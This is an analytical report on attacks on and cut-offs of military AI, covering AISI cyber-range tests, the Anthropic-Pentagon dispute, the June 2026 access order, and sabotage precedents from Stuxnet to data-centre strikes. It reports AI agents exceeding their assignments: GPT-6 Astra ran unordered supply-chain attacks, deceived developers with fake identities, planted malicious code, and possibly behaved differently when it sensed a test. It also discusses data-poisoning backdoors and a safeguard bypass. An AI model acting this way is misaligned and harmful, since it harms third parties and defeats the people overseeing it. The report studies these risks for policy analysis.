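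Like a classified military network, the range keeps all its machines on site, whereas most companies now use cloud services. But AISI started the models inside the range, while a real attacker would first have to break into the classified network. Tests by the developer and an outside evaluator offer some evidence about gaining entry. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model built an attack that ran commands on a computer once its browser opened a file. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, also found a sharp increase in ability in tests on current commercial products with no planted flaws. An army that keeps its planning model on a disconnected network still has to bring in updates, which can carry an attack.

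### Supply-chain attacks that nobody ordered

An attacker can also tamper with software that the victim will later install, which is called a supply-chain attack. AISI's September 2026 simulation tested whether models would do this when it was outside their assignment. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created false identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

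The 29.2% figure reflects both the model's willingness to exceed its assignment and its skill in doing so. A state that ordered the attack would not have to rely on that willingness, so it might succeed more often. But the simulated developers may have been easier to fool than real ones, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block this behaviour. AISI also warns that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Agents have left their tests in real incidents. AISI found that they had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge.

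A supply-chain attack is hard to confine to one victim, since anyone may install the altered component. An attack that nobody ordered adds a danger that theories of deliberate attack leave out. For example, an agent testing a defence company's software might plant malicious code in a component that a rival army also uses. The rival could find the code, trace it to the company and conclude that the company's government is preparing a strike. The government would truthfully deny this, but the rival could not tell from the denial itself whether it was true.

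### Whether cheaper attacks favour the attacker

At $168 for a typical success, a hundred such intrusions would cost less than $17,000. The attacker has the advantage of needing only one way in, while the defender can run the same model on its own network first, with full knowledge of the layout and no need to hide. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*, reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the British government uses AI to find flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to discover. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, argues that AI can also help defenders harden their systems and detect threats.

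Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. The Zero Energy results support this advice, because GPT-6.2 Astra could complete four runs of median length, one after another, in the three days that a company might take to install a fix. Militaries may be slower still, because they have to check that a fix won't disable a weapon and may be unable to reach a submarine until it returns to port.

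Defenders also have little time to prepare for the next model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends. Companies can restrict who uses their best models, but AISI found that two open models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warned that this gap may not hold for the latest jumps in ability. If it does hold, the safeguards on closed models give defenders a few months.

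Easier intrusion could ease Gartzke and Lindsay's commitment problem, because a state that can find a new way in within a day could reveal one to back up a threat and then find another. But if repair also gets faster and defenders close each route within hours, a state that has access to an enemy's AI at the start of a crisis has to use it quickly or lose it. Easier intrusion also makes more governments, companies and criminals possible suspects after an attack.

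The balance between these effects depends on how quickly defenders notice and repair an intrusion. Zero Energy had no defenders, so it could not measure this. Strategists would learn much more from a range in which a model faced a staffed security team.

### Proposals to attack rivals' military AI

Some American writers already want the United States to use such methods. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, urges the United States to covertly poison the data that China and Russia use to train military AI. Enemy drones might then fail to recognise American vehicles. He would begin in peacetime, under US covert-action law, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. He thinks an engineer working secretly for the United States inside a foreign laboratory would be the most effective way to insert the poisoned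 data, though also the riskiest.

Conti claims only that poisoning may "statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification". He expects rivals to screen their data and to try to poison US data too. He considers the United States especially vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. He also accepts that a rival might keep using a corrupted system and blame the United States if the system killed civilians.

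Conti still counts the rival's loss of confidence as a gain, since it may cause hesitation. The vulnerable teams in the NC3 wargame did hold back, which gives him some support, but they knew they were vulnerable. A poisoning campaign works only while the victim doesn't know about it, so for most of the campaign it would produce the overconfident enemy that worries Gartzke and Lindsay. If the victim then discovered one poisoned dataset during a crisis, it might distrust its other systems as well and fall back on whatever it could still control. Conti suggests limiting triggers to clearly defined military situations, which would protect civilians better than general degradation, but he cites no test of whether a poisoner could do this from outside.

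Writing in C4ISRNET, a defence-technology publication, the former Pentagon researcher Chuck de Caro calls for a doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China. He would flood the data used by Chinese language models with misleading material, much as British bombers dropped foil strips to blind German radar. For example, he suggests naming a new fighter aircraft after a celebrity so that searches return useless pictures. He offers no test of this, and the experiments by Souly and colleagues don't support it. Their 250 documents all repeated the same unusual link between a trigger and a response, which unrelated clutter doesn't create.

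His physical measures are more conventional. Data centres need pumps and power, which are often poorly protected, and microwave weapons can burn out a drone's electronics from about three miles away. He also recalls wartime raids on German rocket scientists and the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, and suggests that AI advances that pose an existential threat may meet a similar response. Such attacks would go far beyond disabling a machine, and evidence from wargames and surveys suggests that deaths are the factor most likely to provoke retaliation.

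### Familiar weaknesses with larger consequences

Kunertova takes a calmer view. Her study, a joint project with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, used interviews, a closed workshop and invented scenarios. She concludes that military AI has no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences differ, because an alliance that depends on AI to see, decide and act can lose all three abilities at once. Complex systems also fail on their own, so commanders may struggle to tell sabotage from a fault.

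Zero Energy fits this view. The models broke into an ordinary kind of network, but the price and the amount of human help they needed had changed. The workshop's judgement that people are the weakest part of military AI also looks sound after a model tried to deceive software developers with fake identities. Backdoors in a model fit it less well. Engineers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines, but a model has no such lines, and Souly and colleagues say only that more clean training may eventually remove a backdoor in some settings.

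Workshop participants also discussed escalation in a scenario involving an attack by a swarm of AI-guided drones in the Baltic region. They mostly favoured responding first with diplomacy and electronic warfare. They thought the response would depend on the targets, damage and casualties, regardless of whether the attacker used AI. The scenario did not include an attack on NATO's own AI, so the discussion can't show how the allies would react if an attacker disabled their planning systems.

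Kunertova recommends that NATO keep backup systems and rehearse using them, which would reduce an enemy's gain from striking first. She also recommends delegating some command authority in advance for fast-moving crises and hiding sensitive AI assets from adversaries. But delegation makes unauthorised action easier, and an enemy that doesn't know which data centre supports missile warning is more likely to hit it by mistake.

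The table shows what these tests and expert judgements imply for each kind of attack. "No evidence" means that none of them measured the point in question. None of them measured any of these attacks against a fielded military system.

| Attack | Effect | Likely reliability | Detectability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data and backdoors | Disables, corrupts or removes safeguards, depending on the backdoor | High in the laboratory with 250 documents; no evidence after realistic safety training | Low before the trigger appears; no evidence on how well searches find backdoors | Slow and uncertain; clean training can weaken the backdoor |
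| Misleading an agent's inputs | Corrupts; takes control if the agent can act | No evidence on success rates | Blinded sensors are probably obvious and false inputs less so; no evidence on rates | Probably easy once the false input stops, but the agent's actions may be permanent |
| Breaking into the host network | Can disable, corrupt or take control | High for the best models on an unmonitored simulated network; no evidence against an active security team | No evidence | Probably good if a clean copy exists; no evidence on repair times |

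## Cases of suppliers and governments cutting off AI

A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can stop it without a backdoor or a stolen password. Two American disputes in 2026 show the limits of that power. In one, the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could disable a model the US military was using, and the company denied it under oath. In the other, the US government told Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to two new models, and the company switched them off worldwide the same evening. The main difference was that Anthropic ran the computers only in the second case.

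### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, and signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use the model for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

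Talks about a wider deployment began in autumn 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet fight reliably without human supervision, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance that AI would make possible.

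The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later argued in a post quoted by MeriTalk that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if it builds them into sensitive systems, because operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon. This argument has force whatever one thinks of the two restrictions, because voters can hold a government, but not a supplier, responsible for how the military fights.

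On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Lin points out that these threats contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

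Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that needed time to replace them, like the Pentagon, six months. Hegseth also forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company, an order the government's lawyers later conceded had no legal basis. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

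### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The Pentagon repeated this warning in court. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes its March filing, which argued that the company might act before or during a battle if it felt the military was crossing its "red lines". On 17 March Michael went further, calling such interference "reasonably likely".

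Michael relied partly on two incidents. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation while talking to a military software vendor. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The need to call is more worrying, because a commander who has to ask a supplier's permission during a battle depends on the answer, even if the supplier cannot switch anything off.

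Anthropic replied that it had no such means. In a sworn declaration, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said the company hands a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor and after that can't alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask it. The restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons are promises in a contract, and Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them.

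S&P Global reports that at a hearing on 24 March the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter Claude or cut off access once the model was on government systems. He also conceded that the government had no evidence that the company could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, though an audit was under way. In a new declaration dated the same day, Michael dropped the warning about a shutdown and wrote only about updates.

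### Three separate powers

Both sides argued about "control" without separating three powers: switching off a running model, changing it through updates, and refusing future service. These powers take effect at different speeds, and how much of each a supplier has depends on where the model runs.

| Power | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | Claude on Anthropic's cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a running model | Anthropic swore it could not, and the government dropped the claim | Anthropic did this to two models on 12 June 2026 |
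| Changing it through updates | Anthropic can supply a new model, but the Pentagon tests it and decides whether to install it | Anthropic chooses which version runs and can add filters that intervene during use |
| Refusing future service | The existing model keeps working but gradually falls behind newer ones | The customer loses the model as soon as the service stops |

Of these, only a switch-off during a battle could put an army under pressure within hours, and Anthropic lacked that ability. However, the Pentagon's copy of Claude runs with the help of outside cloud companies, and Lin's order doesn't settle whether one of them could stop it. A customer outside the developer's control may therefore still depend on the company that hosts the model.

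The government's argument about updates was stronger. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. Lin thought the government had failed to explain why these tests were inadequate. But in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, models with a backdoor scored about as well on standard tests as models without one, so the Pentagon's tests might not detect a trigger that a supplier had deliberately hidden.

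That argument applies to every supplier. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden from its users, so replacing Anthropic with a competitor would leave the technical risk unchanged. The Pentagon could reply that motive matters too, and that a company that accepts all lawful uses has less reason to interfere. But judging a supplier by its opinions is much harder than testing its software, and an enemy agent inside a cooperative company could plant a backdoor just as easily.

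Of a supplier's powers, refusing future service takes the longest to have an effect, and an army can prepare for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The threat to refuse was also weaker than it looked, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could invoke the Defense Production Act in response. A ministry in another country that buys the same model has no equivalent law to use against an American company.

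### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two statutes. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also held that the statute before her, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system, covers covert attacks but not an open disagreement about contract terms.

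The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, according to the order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one.

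National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute is broader, covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the trainer's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train Claude not to do things the military needed and believed its contract allowed.

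Neither ruling supports the original warning about a shutdown in battle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The D.C. Circuit found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The article raises the question of whether a cloud company that threatens to suspend a service over unpaid bills might also count as a supply chain risk under this reasoning.

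Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to reconsider the case, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at hostile foreign actors (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

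Michael still calls Anthropic a supply chain risk. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said this was because the company's terms of service rule out work that weapons makers need to do. His March memo made the same complaint alongside the warning about sabotage.

The Pentagon also went on using the model it had described as an unacceptable risk. *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (Allyn, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the military used Claude to identify targets in the war with Iran, though NPR, Allyn's employer, had not confirmed the report. Lin took the government's continued dealings with Anthropic as a sign that it did not really fear sabotage. Another possible explanation, suggested by the six-month transition, is that the Pentagon relied on Claude too heavily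 to drop it at once. A military that relies this heavily on an AI system has to keep using it even if it distrusts the supplier.

This case is poor evidence about how states behave when a supplier can disable their weapons, because the supplier lacked that power, the two parties were in the same country, and one could make the other's products illegal to use. It does show that a contract dispute can quickly turn into an accusation of sabotage, and that the accusation can spread before anyone has checked whether the sabotage is technically possible. The accusation might have lasted longer between two governments, with no judge to demand evidence.

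### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was limited to trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled both models for all customers that night and left its other models running.

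The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that somebody had published a method for doing so on the social network X two days before. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, adds that officials had already tried and failed to stop the release, and that exporting the models or transferring them within the country would now require a licence. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, but the government's worry had some basis, since an earlier Mythos model had broken into a simulated company network in AISI's tests.

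Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models. Earlier controls covered chips and other hardware. A chip that has reached its buyer usually keeps working after the seller's government changes the rules, whereas a customer of a cloud service needs the supplier's cooperation for every answer. (Chinese officials have suspected Nvidia's chips of hiding a feature that would remove this difference.)

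Anthropic had no reliable way to separate foreigners from Americans that evening. Suppose a New York bank has one account for 3,000 employees, some of whom are Canadian or Indian. Anthropic knows that the bank is a customer, but not which employee typed a question or what passport they hold. Many requests don't come directly from a person. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may have built a restricted model into internal tools and autonomous agents that automatically pass on requests from foreign staff. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a Canadian working in New York and cut off an American working in Paris.

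Such a broad shutdown also takes the model away from American banks and laboratories, so a government that expects complaints at home will hesitate to order one. But companies now have a reason to build systems that check users' nationality. If they do, the next order can spare American customers and single out one foreign country, which would make the power to cut off AI easier to use as a threat.

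Access reportedly returned after about 18 days. The outage is weak evidence of what would happen if an army lost an AI system it had used for years, because it was short and the two models had been on sale for only three days when it began. Customers had not yet reorganised their operations around Fable 5, and they could return to the older Claude models they had been using the week before.

### Allies without their supplier

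British customers lost both models without warning. The Mondaq article expresses alarm that a foreign government could do this just by sending a letter. It calls this a national security concern and a systemic risk to the economy, most acute in AI because American companies dominate the market. Lawyers wrote the article for potential clients, so it is better evidence of how the shutdown looked to businesses than of what the British government thought. The article also notes that Britain has similar powers over its own exports under a 2002 law.

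The order wasn't aimed at Britain, and Britain had no reason to see it as the start of an attack. But cutting off a friendly state can change the military balance between that state and its enemies. Suppose state B's army plans its operations with an American model, and the US government suspends foreign access because of a security flaw. B's enemy, A, had no part in the decision but faces a weaker opponent until the suspension ends.

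In the earlier invented example, war cost each side 20, the winner gained 100, and peace was worth 50 to each. With B's AI already off, A's odds improve regardless of who strikes first, so A has no special reason to fear waiting an hour. A attacks only if war is worth more than peace, which here requires a better than 70% chance of winning. If B's loss of the model raises A's chance from 50% to 60%, peace is still better for A. If B has no fallback and A's chance rises to 75%, A has a reason to attack before the service returns, even if it doesn't fear B.

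Keeping the length of a suspension secret may help a little, because A can't be sure how long its opportunity will last, but it also makes planning harder for B. An ally with a tested fallback avoids most of the problem. Advance notice, which agreements between states could cover, would give it time to switch over.

### Laws on emergency shutdown

Legislators in several countries want clearer powers to turn AI off. Two bills in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the AI Emergency Button Act, would require or authorise shutdowns. The Mondaq article reports that American technology companies also want a law on kill switches, with objective criteria that would be less open to political pressure than export controls.

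A British member of parliament has proposed letting the government shut down an AI system, or the data centre running it, if there are reasonable grounds to believe it has been compromised and is likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life. The EU's AI Act already lets authorities order the withdrawal of some high-risk systems. It is unclear how they would enforce this against a system hosted outside the EU that causes harm inside it.

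Such laws address the danger of an AI system that nobody can stop, but they don't help a customer whose system somebody else has stopped. The British amendment, for instance, would let ministers turn off a compromised model, but it wouldn't have helped them restore Fable 5 in June. If Britain and the United States both had shutdown powers, either government could cut off an American model used by a hospital in Leeds.

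The effect of an American shutdown law on users abroad would depend on its details. A law that only authorised officials to order a shutdown in a defined emergency could worry them less than the June order did, if the criteria were public and foreign customers knew what to plan for. Such a law could still stop a service in Tokyo because of an emergency in Texas if the same model served both. A law that exempted foreign users would be hard to apply, because of the same problem that Anthropic could not overcome in June, and it might leave a dangerous model running abroad.

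A law that required every developer to build and keep a working switch would go further. The Pentagon's copy of Claude has no switch that Anthropic can use, and a foreign army might buy an American model on the same terms for that reason. If Congress required a remote switch in such copies, the buyer would know that the US government could disable its system, and would have to worry about who else might steal the means to do so. But a customer who runs published model weights on its own machines can remove a switch or keep it from connecting, so the requirement would constrain cooperative buyers more than hostile ones.

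### Cut-offs between developers

Companies also cut each other off for commercial reasons. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a popular programming tool, after the rocket company SpaceX bought it. SpaceX also owns the developer of the Grok models, so Cursor had become part of a direct competitor. OpenAI proposed to stop the service on 12 November, giving Cursor 76 days to prepare.

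Earlier cases were more abrupt. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the supply of Claude to Windsurf, another programming tool, which OpenAI was then expected to buy. TechCrunch reported that Windsurf's chief executive complained of less than five days' notice. In late July, according to WIRED, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said that OpenAI could still test Claude for safety and compare it with other models.

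These cut-offs fit the earlier argument that competition between firms resembles an arms race more than a crisis between nuclear states. A tool like Cursor can lose customers if it loses access to a favourite model, but it can offer others, and it gains nothing by attacking OpenAI before the deadline. Its new owner can also develop a replacement. The risk of alarming other customers should discourage suppliers from cutting one off, but it evidently did not prevent these cut-offs.

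The cases also show that a change of ownership can suddenly turn an AI developer's customer into a rival. A defence contractor might spend two years building a planning tool on a developer's model and then be bought by that developer's competitor. If the developer withdrew its service in response, an army that had signed no contract with the developer or its competitor would have to find another tool. To the army, this would look much like a deliberate cut-off by an unfriendly supplier, and its government would have to find out quickly that the developer's reasons were commercial.

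### How customers responded

The best evidence of customers changing suppliers comes from the Pentagon dispute. Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and several other agencies cut off their staff's access to Claude. Health officials told employees to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. One company serving the Food and Drug Administration replaced Claude with a competitor's model, and more than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic how the government's action would affect them. Allyn reports that the Pentagon had meanwhile cleared models from OpenAI and xAI for classified systems.

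Most of these customers switched to obey the president or keep their government contracts, not to protect themselves against Anthropic. Their behaviour shows how easily some customers can switch, but not how many would switch out of fear of their supplier. It also suggests that dependence varies greatly within one government. The Treasury needed about a week, while the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

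There is more advice on responding to the June order than evidence of change. The Mondaq article advises businesses to keep AI out of critical processes where they can, to use older models that governments are less likely to restrict, and to practise working by hand or with another provider. It argues that regulators will expect resilience plans to cover a shutdown now that one is foreseeable. Companies that follow this advice will have better fallbacks, even if no government asks them to prepare for war.

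Switching providers protects a customer only against risks that the providers do not share. A British hospital that replaces Claude with an OpenAI model is no longer exposed to a dispute with Anthropic, but the US government could send OpenAI the same letter. A model with published weights, run on the hospital's own machines, would avoid this risk. So would a model built in Britain, but few governments could justify the cost for hospitals alone.

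A switch to local AI models may be a preparation for conflict, but it can also have other motives. A government planning an invasion would want AI that its opponents couldn't switch off. The same switch makes sense for a government that only fears an outage, or for a company that has found a cheaper model. Local models also serve as fallbacks, which in the invented example made both sides slower to attack.

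Independence from a foreign AI supplier could still remove a restraint on war. If China's ports ran on American AI, the threat of losing it might discourage Beijing from starting a war. Replacing that AI would remove the threat, but it would also end any fear that Washington might shut the ports down first. Which effect is stronger would depend on whether dependence restrained Beijing or frightened it, and analysts couldn't tell that from a list of its software purchases. Better evidence would be a change in military alert levels when a supplier threatens a cut-off, or war plans that schedule an attack earlier so that it comes before a suspension date.

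## Cases of covert sabotage and takeover

When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, its customers soon knew who had done it and why, but the victim of covert sabotage may not know that anything has happened. States have sabotaged each other's automated systems for about two decades, and the victims' reactions are the closest historical evidence of how a government might behave after somebody secretly disabled or took over its AI. The comparison is loose because these cases involved no AI. The targets were industrial controllers (Stuxnet), the autopilot of an American drone that Iran captured, modems on the Viasat satellite network and, reportedly, North Korean missiles.

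### Nuclear and missile programmes

The Stuxnet worm took over the controllers that ran the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Outside experts estimate that Iran lost around 1,000 centrifuges. Iranian engineers saw machines breaking in 2009 and 2010 but apparently blamed bad parts or workmanship. A Belarusian security company found the worm in June 2010, and that November Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems with some centrifuges. Iran therefore took months, at least, to learn why its machines were failing. Lindsay, like most researchers, treats American and Israeli responsibility as settled, but neither government has officially admitted it.

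Iran did not respond with military force, but it kept enriching uranium and built up its own hacking forces. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks that blocked the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013. Some analysts see those attacks as revenge for Stuxnet, though nobody has proved it. Lindsay thinks that discovering this kind of sabotage mainly makes the victim more suspicious in later crises, and so could lead to nuclear war only indirectly. This is almost impossible to check against events, because although the United States and Iran were at war in 2026, sixteen years of other disputes had passed since the worm's discovery.

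Stuxnet also illustrates Acton's point that a victim can't easily tell spying from sabotage. Lindsay notes that it began as a spying operation and only later interfered with the machinery.

In another case that Lindsay mentions, Israel reportedly used cyber operations in 2007 to disable Syrian air defences while its aircraft bombed a nuclear site. Israel has since admitted the bombing but has not said how its aircraft got past the radars. Syria knew at once that it was under attack, but it denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the ruins and did not strike back. If the reports are right, this is an example of what Acton means by a "pause button", because the attacker needed the radars to fail for only one night. But Syria was much weaker than Israel and wanted to hide what it had been building, so its restraint is little evidence of how a strong state would react.

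The evidence on North Korea is weaker still. In March 2017 the *New York Times* reported that in 2014 President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile tests. Many tests failed in those years, but it is unknown whether sabotage caused the failures, since new missiles often fail anyway. Lindsay writes only that the United States "may have" interfered. North Korea successfully launched its first intercontinental missiles in July 2017, so any sabotage at most delayed the programme. It has never been clear whether the North Koreans detected an intrusion, and their visible response was to keep testing.

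North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state among these victims, which makes the uncertainty frustrating. Even a false report could have led it to suspect sabotage the next time a test failed, the kind of suspicion Acton describes.

### The captured drone

In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170, a largely secret American reconnaissance drone. The US-led force in Afghanistan had said only that the aircraft might be one its operators had lost while flying it over the west of the country. Accounts still differ on how the drone came down, though nobody now disputes that Iran recovered it largely intact.

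An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that his colleagues had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which put it on autopilot. He said they then broadcast false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. Military receivers can use encrypted navigation signals that are hard to imitate, so the Iranian account is doubtful but possible. Neither government has published evidence that would settle the matter.

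If the engineer was right, Iran took over the aircraft by deceiving its sensors, without altering its software, and the incident would be the nearest known precedent for capturing a rival's AI-guided drone. Otherwise, Iran claimed credit for a fault. Both governments had a motive for their accounts, because a hijacking would have flattered Iran and embarrassed the United States. Similar disputes seem likely whenever a military AI system fails near an enemy. Outsiders will struggle to tell a takeover from a crash, and some governments may prepare for a capability that their rival doesn't have.

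President Obama asked Iran to return the drone. Iran refused and complained to the United Nations about the intrusion into its airspace. The United States took no military action, as Lin-Greenberg's experiments would suggest when an unarmed drone is lost and nobody dies. It was also in a weak position to complain, because the drone had been spying on Iran.

### An attack that crossed borders

The attack on Viasat began about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The attackers entered the network that manages the company's satellite modems and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of them. Customers noticed immediately. The attack took minutes, but some users faced weeks of disruption because Viasat had to ship replacement modems.

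The attack's military value is less certain. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later said the armed forces had used the satellite link mainly as a backup to land lines. If so, Ukraine's forces could still communicate by land line, and Russia gained less than one might assume from the number of modems it disabled.

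Many of those modems were in other European countries. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept producing electricity because they could run automatically. Germany belongs to NATO, so on the first day of a major war, an attack had damaged equipment in a country the alliance is bound to defend. Neither Germany nor NATO treated it as a reason to fight. The damage was small, nobody had died, and the attackers' main target was plainly elsewhere. The decision might have been harder if the attack had disabled an AI model used by both the Ukrainian army and a German hospital.

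The European Union, Britain and the United States formally blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days after the attack. Most people had already concluded that Russia was responsible, because Russian tanks crossed the border within an hour or so of the modems failing. A government investigating a failed AI system in peacetime would not have an invasion as evidence of who was responsible.

### Strikes on data centres

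On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone came down near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, according to a company statement carried by Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, judged this to be the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. It also reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure.

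Amazon divides its data centres in a region into separate zones, so that customers' systems can keep running if one zone has a fire or power cut. The drone strikes put two of the three UAE zones out of action at the same time. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that banking and payments were among the services that failed. Water from firefighting systems added to the blast damage, and Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Spreading systems across two zones had prepared customers for an accident in one of them, but not for an attacker who could choose to hit both.

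Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports that on 24 March Amazon confirmed new problems in Bahrain after drone attacks in the area and was moving customers to data centres elsewhere in the world. A ride-hailing app can run from abroad, but a ministry that has to keep its records inside the country, or an army that needs quick answers from a nearby model, may not be able to move.

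We can't tell from these strikes whether attacking a data centre would start a war, because the war had already begun. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes them as part of a barrage against several Gulf states, launched the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. It is also unclear how much AI use the drone strikes stopped. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, but it did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations.

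Iran also made threats against data centres. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) recounts that about a month after the first strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets, and then threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion AI data centre in the UAE. It states that Iran did not carry out these threats, but Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* describes reports of another hit on Amazon in Bahrain one day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American firms. Amazon had not confirmed the hit. Iran could name a target and still be able to attack it, because defending a data centre against drones takes longer than patching a software flaw.

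### Breaches that nobody ordered

In the 2026 intrusions, AI agents broke into systems that were mostly ordinary websites and servers, so the cases are weak evidence about how a victim reacts to losing its AI. They are much better evidence about how long it takes to work out who is responsible, because the companies that owned the agents later searched their records and published dates.

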